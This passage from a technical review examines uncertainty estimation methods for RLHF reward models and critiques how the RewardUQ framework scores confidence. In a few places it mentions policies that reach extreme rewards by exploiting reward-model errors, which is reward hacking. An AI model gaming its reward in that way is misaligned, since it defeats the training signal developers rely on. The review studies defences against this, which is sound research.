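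Each adapter produces its own version of the embedding, whereas heads on a frozen embedding all share the same one. With adapters, one member can therefore learn to separate real citations from invented ones while another does not, and their disagreement will show up in u.

All eight adapters still start from one pretrained model, so the result of Eisenstein and colleagues applies to them too. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) sort methods by how they generate different predictions and how much of the network they use. They find the strongest uncertainty estimates when several complete networks have reached distinct solutions to the training problem. Small corrections to one set of pretrained weights may not produce solutions that differ as much.

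### Dropout in a model trained by direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: the best policy π is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ), where π_ref is the starting model, here called the reference model. Solving for the reward gives:

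r(x, y) = τ·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ·log Z(x)

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. For example, suppose the log-probability of response A has risen from −45 to −40, and that of response B has fallen from −60 to −62. If τ = 0.1 and we leave out the last term, their rewards are 0.5 and −0.2. The margin of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% probability that A is preferred.

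Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. It cancels out of the margin because it depends only on the prompt, but it adds another unknown constant to the reward of a single response.

Dropout sets a random selection of the numbers in an embedding to zero. Networks normally use it only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards, so the same response receives a different score each time. *RewardUQ* samples 20 of these random selections, called masks, and applies them just before the final layer, which converts embeddings into word probabilities. The mean of the 20 implicit rewards is r, and their standard deviation is u. Training adjusts the whole language model and uses a new mask for each training pair.

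Only the masks vary between the 20 scores, and a short calculation shows what their spread depends on. The final layer computes weighted sums of the embedding, Σ w_i·z_i. If dropout removes each number with probability p and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged, the standard deviation of such a sum is:

√( p/(1 − p) · Σ w_i²·z_i² )

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights and the embedding. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) reports that Ian Osband raised a similar objection in 2016, arguing that Monte Carlo dropout estimates risk (the randomness built into the model) rather than uncertainty. The spread does depend strongly on the dropout rate p. *RewardUQ* searched over rates from 0.01 to 0.1, and with the same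 weights, moving from the lowest to the highest would multiply the spread by 3.3. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) also found that the quality of the estimates depends heavily on the rate and the number of dropout layers, and that dropout had persistent difficulty detecting inputs unlike the training data.

*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared the method with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks on simple regression problems. Dropout sometimes gave lower uncertainty away from the training data than near it, whereas both alternatives gave higher uncertainty there. Dropout might work better in a language model, but since it failed on curves with one input, it needs strong evidence before anyone relies on it to recognise unfamiliar responses.

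Two further weaknesses are specific to the version in *RewardUQ*. First, the masks act only on the last step, so the spread misses uncertainty about all the earlier layers, even though DPO trained them. Second, the uncertainty u can grow with a response's length, because the response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (words and word fragments). A response four times as long has about twice the uncertainty if the masks disturb each token independently, and four times as much if the disturbances move together. A penalty based on u could therefore act as a penalty on length.

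### A Bayesian linear head

The fourth method trains a single linear head and calculates how far its weights could be wrong. The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's components, r = θᵀz. The method starts from a prior in which each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/κ. After training, it requires the posterior distribution, which describes the weights that remain plausible given the preference pairs.

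That distribution has no simple formula, so the method uses a Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable weights and measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves downwards around them. A sharp curve means that even a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, which leaves little uncertainty. The curvature in all directions forms a matrix called the Hessian, and its inverse is the covariance of the approximating normal distribution:

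H = Σ p(1 − p)·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + κI

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

The sum runs over the training pairs, and I is the identity matrix. For each pair, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. A pair reduces uncertainty only in the direction in which its two embeddings differ, and the reduction is largest when p is near 0.5.

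*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p). An example with two features and κ = 1 shows the effect. Suppose 400 pairs differ by 1 in a common feature and 4 pairs differ by 1 in a rare feature. The model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.95 in each of the 400 pairs and 0.5 in each of the 4. The table gives u for a response in which one feature is 1 and the other is 0.

| Feature | Pairs | Weighted H | u | Unweighted H | u |
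|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 20 | 0.22 | 401 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 5 | 0.45 |

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, dropping it gives every pair at least four times its correct weight. Where the data outweigh the prior assumption, u is then at most half as large as it should be. A single β cannot correct this when the pairs' probabilities differ, because a pair with a probability of 0.5 gets four times its correct weight and one with a probability of 0.95 gets 21 times. In the example, the rare feature is about three times as uncertain as the common one when the factor is included and nine times when it is dropped.

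The simplification comes from active learning, where it saves a lot of computation. The factor depends on the head's current weights, so keeping it would mean recalculating the whole sum after every new batch of labels. Without the factor, each new pair adds one term to the sum. An evaluation that trains each model once, as *RewardUQ* does, would have to calculate the factors only once.

With a frozen backbone, the unweighted H depends only on which pairs are in the dataset, not on their labels. Replacing every label with a random one would therefore leave u unchanged.

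The printed formulas also imply two different priors. The training loss averages the cross-entropy over the n pairs before adding (κ/2)·‖θ‖², while the Hessian sums over the pairs before adding κ. To match the loss, the Hessian would need to add nκ instead. For UltraFeedback, one of the training sets, n is about 62,000, so if the code follows the formulas, the uncertainty in any direction that no pair constrains is about 250 times what the training penalty implies. Embeddings contain such directions, for example features that depend only on the prompt. This excess uncertainty may be why the Bayesian head ended up with a β of 0.5, even though the missing factor makes u too small elsewhere.

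*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula but builds the matrix from the embeddings of single responses. This matters when, for example, a feature has the value 1 in both responses of all 400 pairs. The feature cancels out of the differences, so in *RewardUQ* its weight remains as uncertain as at the start, with u = 1. In the matrix of single embeddings it appears 800 times, and u falls to 0.035 (up to a constant factor). The larger value is right for the reward itself, because no comparison has tested the feature. The smaller value measures how familiar the response is, which has the advantage of ignoring the arbitrary constant of each prompt. However, it also gives low uncertainty to a trait that every response in the dataset had and no labeller ever judged.

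*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) removes the constant in another way. For a group of responses to the same prompt, it calculates how far the head's weights would have to move before a response's reward crossed the group's average. This equals the gap between the reward and the average reward, divided by the distance between the response's embedding and the average embedding. Anything the responses share cancels out of both the gap and the distance, because each is measured from the group's average.

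A Bayesian head's uncertainty estimate leaves out uncertainty about the embedding. If people's choices depend on something missing from the embedding, u still shrinks with each new pair, even though the rewards are wrong. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that extends the Laplace approximation to the weights of LoRA adapters. This extension includes some of the uncertainty about the backbone in the estimate, but it requires approximating a much larger Hessian.

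### Models that predict their own spread

*RewardUQ* leaves out the models that predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response, because they treat the reward itself as random.

The model of Lou and colleagues, called URM, outputs a mean m and the logarithm of a standard deviation s for each rated attribute. They tried two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the rating R, which apart from a constant is:

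log s + (R − m)² / (2s²)

For a group of similar responses, this loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared error, so training moves s toward the typical distance between the ratings and the prediction. The other loss is the squared distance between the rating R and a random score m + αs, where α is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over α, it equals (R − m)² + s², which is lowest when s is zero, however noisy the ratings are. Any spread left after training therefore depends more on the initial value of s and the length of training than on how much people disagree. The random scores may still help the model learn better means, but they give no reason to trust the standard deviations.

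URM combines the attribute scores into one reward with a weighted sum, but adds up their variances without weights. If verbosity has a weight of zero, uncertainty in the verbosity score cannot affect the reward, yet it still raises the uncertainty estimate. If the attributes are independent, multiplying each variance by the square of its weight would fix this.

Lou and colleagues measure disagreement among their three models by the largest gap between any two of their rewards. The expected gap grows with the size of the ensemble, from 1.7 standard deviations for three normally distributed rewards to 3.7 for twenty, so a threshold or a β chosen for one ensemble size will not suit another. Their alternative measure is the largest variance that any member predicts, which does not reflect disagreement between the predicted means.

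Sun and colleagues train their model, PURM, on ordinary preference pairs. The averaged Bradley-Terry probability in its loss has no exact formula, so training draws random margins from a normal distribution with mean m(A) − m(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)². The uncertainty estimate is a response's average overlap with other responses, and for two distributions the overlap is:

√( 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

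Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 0.61 for means that are 2 apart and 0.01 for means that are 6 apart. The method therefore treats a response with an extreme reward as almost certain. This is deliberate, because if the distributions are right, two rewards that are far apart are unlikely to be in the wrong order. But a policy can also get extreme rewards by exploiting an error in the reward model. The danger is greatest for the first few responses that do this. Sun and colleagues compare each response with up to a million of the most recently scored ones, so once many responses exploit the same error, their distributions overlap and the uncertainty estimate rises again.

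Both kinds of spread fit the common output poorly. If u is a predicted standard deviation, the bounds describe how much the reward varies, and they stay wide no matter how many labels the developers collect. If u is an overlap, it has no units and cannot exceed 1, so with β = 2 the bounds would reach at most 2 points on either side of the reward, whether typical rewards differ by 1 point or by 50.

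### Quantiles and conformal intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* presents UARM, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. Its model outputs a series of quantiles (values below which a given share of the scores should fall) and uses the median as the reward.

The model learns each quantile by minimizing an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is 1 point too high adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when nine in ten scores lie below the prediction. The intervals between neighbouring quantiles should each contain the same share of scores, so scores are most concentrated where the intervals are narrowest.

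These intervals are only as good as the model, so a conformal procedure adjusts them using data that the model did not train on:

1. Developers set aside a calibration set, here 20% of the training data.
2. For each response in it, they find the shortest run of m neighbouring intervals for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record the first m whose run contains the actual score.
3. They sort these counts. For 90% coverage and 999 calibration responses, they take the 900th smallest.
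4. For a new response, the prediction interval is the shortest run with that number of intervals.

For new responses from the same source as the calibration set, the result should contain the actual score at least 90% of the time on average.

The interval can be asymmetrical, and the common output would lose that asymmetry. Suppose a response scored on a ten-point scale has a median of 8 and an interval from 3 to 9. Half the interval's width is 3, so symmetrical bounds around the median would run from 5 to 11. These bounds would go past the top of the scale and exclude the low scores that were the main reason for caution. Centring the bounds on 6 would restore the interval but change the reward from 8 to 6.

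Converting an interval's width into a standard deviation is easy to get wrong. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, 1.645 on each side of the mean. UARM divides the full width by 1.645 to get the noise it uses in reinforcement learning, which gives twice the correct standard deviation and four times the correct variance.

UARM also needs different data. Its losses and its calibration both require a numerical score for each response, so a dataset that records only which of two responses people preferred is not enough. The width mostly reflects how much scores vary among responses that the model represents similarly, so it is not an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in *RewardUQ*'s sense.

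### The margin alone

The margin between two responses' reward scores is the uncertainty signal that takes the least computation, and it needs no new method. Some systems for choosing which pairs to label treat a small margin as a sign of uncertainty.

A margin is the difference between the rewards of two responses, so it cannot provide an uncertainty u for a single response. Setting u to zero would satisfy the format, but both bounds would then equal the reward and every prediction would count as certain. Reporting the margin as an uncertainty estimate would be just as misleading, because a reward model can easily produce a large margin on a topic it was not trained on.

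### What each method costs to run

When the backbone is large, running it takes nearly all the compute, so the compute needed to score a response depends mostly on the number of passes through the backbone.

| Method | Backbone passes per response | Extra work per response |
|---|---|---|
| K separate reward models | K | None |
| Small heads | 1 | 20 small networks |
| LoRA adapters | 8 | 8 linear heads |
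| Dropout with DPO | 2 (policy and reference model) | Final layer repeated for 20 masks |
| Bayesian linear head | 1 | One product with a stored matrix |
| URM or PURM | 1 | For PURM, overlap with stored distributions |
| UARM | 1 | Search for the shortest run of intervals |
| Margin | 1 | None |

The number of multiplications in the Bayesian head's matrix product grows with the square of the embedding's length. An embedding of 2,500 numbers requires about 6 million multiplications, while running a backbone with 4 billion parameters on a 500-token response requires about 2 trillion.

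When developers choose response pairs to label from a fixed pool, a frozen backbone has to process each response only once. They can store the embeddings and retrain the heads after every batch of labels with very little compute. Adapters change the embeddings, so developers have to run the backbone again for every ensemble member after each round of training.

In reinforcement learning, training has to wait while each new response is scored, and separate reward models must all stay in memory meanwhile. Adapters use much less memory because they share one backbone, but Zhang, Ton and colleagues warn that querying every adapter for every response can become a serious bottleneck. Computational demands also limited *RewardUQ*, which tested the small heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters but adapters and dropout only on those of up to 4 billion.

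## Scoring confidence against correctness

*RewardUQ* treats a preference prediction as confident when the confidence bounds of the two responses don't overlap. It then checks these confident predictions against the labels. When the bounds don't overlap, the same response stays ahead even if each reward is off by β times its uncertainty estimate.

### Four outcomes

The win rate is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Ties count as incorrect. *RewardUQ* also classifies each correct or incorrect prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap, and unconfident if they do. For example, if the rewards are 3 and 1, β is 2, and the uncertainty estimates are 0.4 and 0.5, the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0 to 2, so the prediction is confident. If the second estimate were 0.7, its interval would reach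 2.4 and overlap the first, making the prediction unconfident.

| | Intervals apart | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scored higher | Confident true (CT) | Unconfident true (UT) |
| Preferred response not scored higher | Confident false (CF) | Unconfident false (UF) |

Each rate is a share of all pairs, so the four add up to 1, and CT plus UT gives the win rate. Ordinary binary classification would need eight outcomes because it also separates positive from negative cases. That distinction doesn't apply to preference pairs, because swapping the two responses turns one class into the other.

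On RewardBench, *RewardUQ* computes the rates within each of the four categories and then averages the categories with equal weight. A confident mistake in a small category therefore affects the averaged rates more than one in a large category.

### One number from three rates

Three of the four rates fix the remaining one, so a full description of a reward model on this test takes three numbers. To rank models, *RewardUQ* compresses them into one. With w for the win rate, the ranking score is:

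RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the score is the confident share of the right predictions minus the confident share of the wrong ones. It can then range from −1 to 1 whatever the win rate, so a poor reward model can tie with an excellent one. At α = 1, both denominators equal 1 and the score is CT − CF, which cannot exceed the win rate w. A model with no uncertainty then scores 2w − 1, which depends only on accuracy.

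*RewardUQ* chooses α = 0.2 to balance these two extremes. The choice is a judgement about the shape of the formula, supported by a plot of how the weights change with the win rate. The paper gives no application or experiment that favours 0.2 over other values.

The framework's appendix describes the information a single number loses and gives examples of different models that tie at each extreme. The table lists these examples, with 110 pairs in each row, and also shows the scores at α = 0.2.

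| | CT | UT | CF | UF | Win rate | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| More accurate | 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| More often confident | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Unconfident predictions mostly wrong | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Five times the confident mistakes | 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 91% | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

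At α = 0, the first three models tie because the score depends only on the difference between two proportions. At α = 1, the first, fourth and fifth tie because the score ignores unconfident predictions and each extra confident mistake cancels one extra confident success.

Setting α to 0.2 breaks all of these ties, but it oddly favors the fourth model over the first. The two models make the same numbers of correct and incorrect confident predictions, and the fourth is wrong on 60 of its 68 unconfident pairs, yet its score is almost twice as high. Few trained reward models would do that badly on unconfident pairs. But if the fourth model guessed on those pairs and got half of them right, its win rate would be 67% and its score 0.45, still well above the first model's 0.33. For any α below 1, improving the unconfident predictions while leaving the confident ones unchanged lowers the score,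 because it increases the denominator under CT and decreases the one under CF. The fourth model's confidence does separate right from wrong much better, but the score is hard to defend as a way to rank reward models that somebody might use.

### Three models with the same win rate

Holding the win rate fixed removes that problem and leaves only the trade-off between confident successes and confident mistakes. Suppose three reward models all have a win rate of 0.8. The first assigns zero uncertainty to every prediction, so all its predictions are confident.

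| | CT | CF | Wrong among confident | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

At α = 0.2, the denominators are 0.84 and 0.36. The moderate model scores 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. Only about 3% of the cautious model's confident predictions are wrong, but it still ranks below the model that gives no information about its reliability.

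A short calculation explains why. Suppose a model becomes confident about an additional batch of pairs, of which a share t are right. The two denominators always add up to 1 + α, and the score rises only if:

t > (w + α(1 − w)) / (1 + α)

With w = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the break-even point is 0.70. It equals the win rate at α = 0 and one half at α = 1. Removing all uncertainty from the cautious model would raise its score, because it would become confident about another 69% of pairs and be right on 72% of them. Doing the same to the moderate model would lower its score, because it would add 45% of pairs with only 67% right. The order in the table is also sensitive to α. If α were below about 0.14, the cautious model would overtake the one with no uncertainty, and if α were above about 0.29, the model with no uncertainty would come first.

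Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and an undecided pair a penalty of k, for instance because a person then has to judge it. For every 100 pairs, the total penalty is 20 for the model with no uncertainty, 5 + 45k for the moderate model, and 1 + 69k for the cautious one. The cautious model has the lowest total when k is below 1/6, the moderate one when k is between 1/6 and 1/3, and the model with no uncertainty when k is above 1/3. The ranking score's full order at α = 0.2 matches the order by total penalty only when the penalty for a wrong decision is between 3 and about 3.6 times the penalty for an undecided pair.

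Some uses fall near that range. A developer who uses a reward model to label a small, fixed set of response pairs as training data may lose more by discarding 69% of them than by accepting some wrong labels. Paying people to judge those 69% could also be too expensive if an occasional wrong label does little harm.

For several other uses the order is wrong:

- A developer who can generate as many candidate pairs as needed loses almost nothing by discarding the unconfident ones, and should prefer labels that are 3% wrong to labels that are 20% wrong.
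- If a person or a stronger model checks the unconfident pairs in a setting where mistakes are serious, such as medical advice, 1 unchecked mistake per 100 pairs is far better than 20.
- For choosing which pairs to label, a model with zero uncertainty everywhere is useless, since its estimates give no reason to pick one pair over another.

A more general argument against the order is that the cautious model provides more information. Users who ignore its bounds still get rewards that are right 80% of the time, the same as with the model that has no uncertainty. Users who keep the bounds can also pick out a reliable 31% of pairs, which they can't do with a model that marks everything as certain.

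*RewardUQ* motivates the score by saying that confident true predictions help active learning and identify reliable training data, while confident false ones mislead. It acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs that may not suit every downstream use. The worked example suggests that they do not suit some of the uses that motivated the score.

### Confident mistakes that are not the model's fault

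The four outcomes compare a model's confidence about rewards with labels that are partly random, because labellers sometimes prefer the response with the lower true reward. A reward model that predicted every reward exactly should report no epistemic uncertainty, but the test would count each of those labels as a confident mistake. If this randomness limited the model to a win rate of 0.8, it would score 0.40, below the moderate model's 0.46.

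RewardBench reduces this problem because most of its labels are based on reasons that can be checked. UltraFeedback, on which *RewardUQ* tunes its methods, lacks this safeguard because its preferences come from a language model's ratings. On that dataset, the ranking score may favour settings that widen the bounds to cover label noise rather than epistemic uncertainty.

### How much depends on β

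Two intervals are apart when the gap between the rewards exceeds β times the sum of the uncertainty estimates:

|r(A) − r(B)| > β·(u(A) + u(B))

Each pair therefore counts as confident only while β is below a critical value, |r(A) − r(B)| / (u(A) + u(B)). As β grows from zero, pairs drop out of the confident group one after another, and the score moves from its value for no uncertainty (0.40 in the example) to 0, when every prediction is unconfident.

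All three rows of the last table could therefore come from a single reward model, with β near 0 in the first row, moderate in the second and large in the third. Ranking the rows would then only rank three values of β. It also follows that any method can reach at least its no-uncertainty score if β is small enough. When a method scores lower than that, its β is too large for this test, and the result does not show that its estimates are in the wrong order.

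*RewardUQ* gives the Bayesian head a smaller β than the small heads and dropout, which is legitimate because the methods' estimates have different scales. Its hyperparameter searches cover learning rates, regularisation strengths and dropout rates, but not β. A fair comparison needs a common rule for choosing β, such as picking the value that maximises each method's score on validation data. Without such a rule, part of the difference between two methods' scores may come from how well each β suits the test. The calibration thresholds that *RewardUQ* applies before ranking only partly limit the freedom to choose β.

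Another rule is to compare methods at the same coverage, the share of cases in which a system commits to an answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this for language models that decline to answer some questions. Models trained to abstain have a single fixed coverage, while a confidence threshold can produce any coverage, so the study adjusts the threshold until the coverages match and then compares error rates. For reward models, one could set β separately for each method so that half of its predictions are confident, then rank the methods by how few mistakes they make in that half.

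### Overlap is a strict test

Requiring that the intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary, because separate intervals usually overstate the uncertainty of the margin. The table shows how large the margin must be when both estimates are 1 and β is 2.

| Test | Required margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals do not overlap | 4.00 |
| Margin test, independent errors | 2.83 |
| Margin test, error correlation of 0.9 | 0.89 |

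If two reward estimates have independent, normally distributed errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the margin between them would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time when the true rewards are equal. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is therefore about ten times as strict as a 5% test.

A smaller β would correct this strictness if it were the same for every pair, but it depends on the correlation between the two rewards' errors, which varies across pairs and methods. In the earlier example, the three ensemble members scored A at 1, 3 and 5 and B at 0, 2 and 4, so they all agree on a margin of 1. Under the overlap test, their prediction still counts as unconfident once β exceeds 0.25. Another pair with the same margin, but with independent errors and an uncertainty estimate of 0.4 for each reward, counts as confident until β reaches 1.25, even though its margin is uncertain.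 The test therefore ranks the two pairs in the wrong order of confidence, whatever the value of β.

One way around the problem is to train a model on margins from the start. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a pairwise reward model, which reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a margin with one uncertainty estimate. They do this because preference data determine single rewards only up to an arbitrary constant. Such a model can't score a response on its own, so in reinforcement learning they compare every response with the others in its group.

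### Measures that need no threshold

Sorting pairs by their critical β, from highest to lowest, puts the most confident predictions first. The order does not depend on the choice of β, and multiplying all of a method's uncertainty estimates by ten does not change it. Two standard measures use only this order and the labels. *RewardUQ* reports neither, although its outputs are enough to compute both.

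The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Lowering the threshold step by step produces the points on the curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and random confidence would give 0.5.

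The ranking score at α = 0 is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal at the point determined by β. The area under the curve uses every point, so it doesn't depend on β.

The risk-coverage curve shows how often a system is wrong when it keeps only its most confident predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

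Suppose two methods each judge ten pairs and get eight right. Method A is wrong on its third and tenth most confident pairs, and method B is wrong on its fifth and seventh.

| Pairs kept | A: pair added | A: error rate | B: pair added | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33% | Right | 0% |
| 4 | Right | 25% | Right | 0% |
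| 5 | Right | 20% | Wrong | 20% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | Right | 17% |
| 7 | Right | 14% | Wrong | 29% |
| 8 | Right | 12.5% | Right | 25% |
| 9 | Right | 11% | Right | 22% |
| 10 | Wrong | 20% | Right | 20% |

There are 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. For method A, two right predictions outrank the first mistake and all eight outrank the second, which gives a ROC area of 10/16, or 0.63. For method B, the counts are four and five, which gives an area of 9/16, or 0.56, so A is better by this measure. The error rates average 0.153 for A and 0.132 for B, so B is better by the risk-coverage curve.

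Both verdicts are reasonable. A developer who keeps only the four most confident labels gets no mistakes from B and one from A. A developer who can have a person check one pair in ten would prefer A, because its least confident prediction is wrong, and checking it leaves one mistake, compared with two for B. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the general point that, for classifiers that abstain, a higher ROC area does not guarantee a better trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so choosing methods by ROC area can favour the wrong one.

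The two measures disagree because they weight mistakes differently. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that a mistake at the top of the confidence order stays in the kept set at every level of coverage. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for a mistake's weight in the area for large samples. If a share q of all predictions have higher confidence than the mistake, its weight is −ln(q). The weight is 4.6 for a mistake that only 1% of predictions outrank, 0.69 for one in the middle, and close to zero for one at the very bottom. This weighting suits the filtering of training data, because a developer will use the top of the order. It also makes the area sensitive to a handful of pairs, and a wrong label on one of them heavily penalizes the method.

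A variant divides the number of mistakes by all pairs instead of by the pairs kept, so the weight on a mistake falls in equal steps from the most confident prediction to the least. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.10 on this variant, so A is ahead again. For a fixed set of right and wrong predictions, the variant always ranks confidence estimates in the same order as the ROC area.

### What each measure leaves out

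The area under the ROC curve does not measure the win rate. A reward model that is right 60% of the time can match or exceed the area of one that is right 95% of the time, because obvious mistakes are easier to detect than subtle ones.

The risk-coverage area has the opposite weakness. If confidence is assigned at random, the expected error rate is the same at every coverage, so the expected area equals the overall error rate. A reward model with a win rate of 0.9 and meaningless uncertainty estimates would therefore get about 0.10 and score better than both A and B. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes the measure as mixing accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty. A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give, which is 0.031 when eight out of ten are correct. The malware study uses this corrected version but still interprets it alongside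 overall performance, because the subtraction does not make it independent of accuracy. Reporting either the ROC area with the win rate or the whole risk-coverage curve avoids confusing accuracy with uncertainty quality.

Because both measures use only the order of the predictions, neither can detect estimates of the wrong size, which would upset a penalty.

Predictions with large margins are right more often, even when the reward model has no uncertainty estimate. If a method gave every response the same u, the critical β would depend only on the margin, and the method could still achieve a respectable ROC area and ranking score. Comparing the method with the same reward model's margins alone shows how much the uncertainty estimate contributes, but the ranking score does not include this baseline.

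Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *WILDREWARD* how strong that baseline can be. They trained reward models on feedback that users gave during ordinary conversations with chatbots, and these models output a score with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect subtle errors, the models were right on 77 to 78% of pairs. About half the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87%. An uncertainty method tested on similar data would have to do better than that to justify its extra computation.

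The same work reports a "ROC-AUC", which is the probability that a response users liked receives a higher reward than one they disliked, across 948 responses to different prompts. It tests whether rewards are comparable between prompts, but does not measure whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Error detection in recent studies of reward models

Few studies have applied these measures to reward models trained on preference pairs. Xu and colleagues come closest. They trained their pairwise model on 6,766 preference pairs, with an output layer whose uncertainty estimate grows as an input moves away from the training data. They sorted the pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench into ten equal groups by uncertainty, and accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. The estimate excludes the pair's margin, so this result is evidence about epistemic uncertainty alone.

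They support the trend with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, which are this small mostly because of the number of pairs (2,985 and 11,943). If they calculated the correlation over individual pairs, p-values of that size correspond to a rank correlation of only about −0.2, or a ROC area between 0.6 and 0.7. So the estimate detects errors, but it still assigns less uncertainty to many wrong predictions than to many right ones.

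The most complete figures come from language models that act as judges, reading both responses and naming the better one. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four such judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. To measure confidence, they ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, and average the two probabilities. Confidence is the distance of this average from 0.5, so it is related to the margin.

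The ROC area for this measure ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 on RewardBench and from 0.71 to 0.74 on Chatbot Arena, where the labels are votes by ordinary users. Noisier labels could explain the drop, because no confidence measure can predict which individual votes will go against the majority. The confidence that judges stated in words predicted correctness no better than chance, with areas between 0.45 and 0.50.

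Their results also include real cases of the disagreements in the ten-pair example. Showing the smallest judge each pair in both orders and checking whether its two verdicts agreed raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 75.7% to 80.7% but lowered its ROC area from 0.73 to 0.67. Most developers would still choose the more accurate judge.

Badshah and colleagues also measured coverage at a fixed error limit, which amounts to choosing a risk on the risk-coverage curve and reading off the coverage. They set the threshold using labelled calibration pairs. For a limit of 10%, each accepted judgement adds 0.1 to a total if it is right and subtracts 0.9 if it is wrong, and the threshold is as loose as possible while the total stays at 1 or more. The expected error rate on new pairs from the same source then stays within the limit. Under this limit, the 14-billion-parameter judge could decide 89%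 of RewardBench pairs and the 70-billion-parameter judge 94%, although the smaller one had the higher ROC area (0.81 against 0.76) and nearly the same accuracy. On MT-Bench, which consists of human preferences about multi-turn conversations, the same two judges could decide only 50% and 54%. A developer can act on such numbers directly, but the guarantee no longer holds when the distribution of pairs changes, as it does once a policy starts to learn from the judgements.

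Some studies use the area under the precision-recall curve, which can be misleadingly high when most predictions are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), which covers models that check each step of a solution, reports it alongside the ROC area and notes that an uninformative measure's score equals the share of verifications that are correct. The smallest judge in *SCOPE* was right on 80.7% of RewardBench pairs, so random confidence would already score about 0.81, which makes the judge's precision-recall area of 0.93 less impressive than it looks.

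For reward models trained on ratings, the counterpart of a risk-coverage curve uses squared errors instead of mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports one point on this curve, the error on the least uncertain half of the test responses. This figure can mislead because error also tends to fall when the selected ratings vary less. On the HelpSteer dataset, the mean squared error was 0.611 for a random half and 0.437 for the half that dropout marked as least uncertain, a reduction of 28%. But R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.357 to 0.369. Together, the two figures imply that ratings in dropout's half varied about 27% less than those in the random half. Dropout had mostly picked responses with typical ratings, which any model would predict with small errors. Pairwise labels have no such spread, but a similar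 problem can arise when a method is confident mainly about easy pairs. Comparing the method with the margin can reveal this.

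## Calibration of preference probabilities and their bounds

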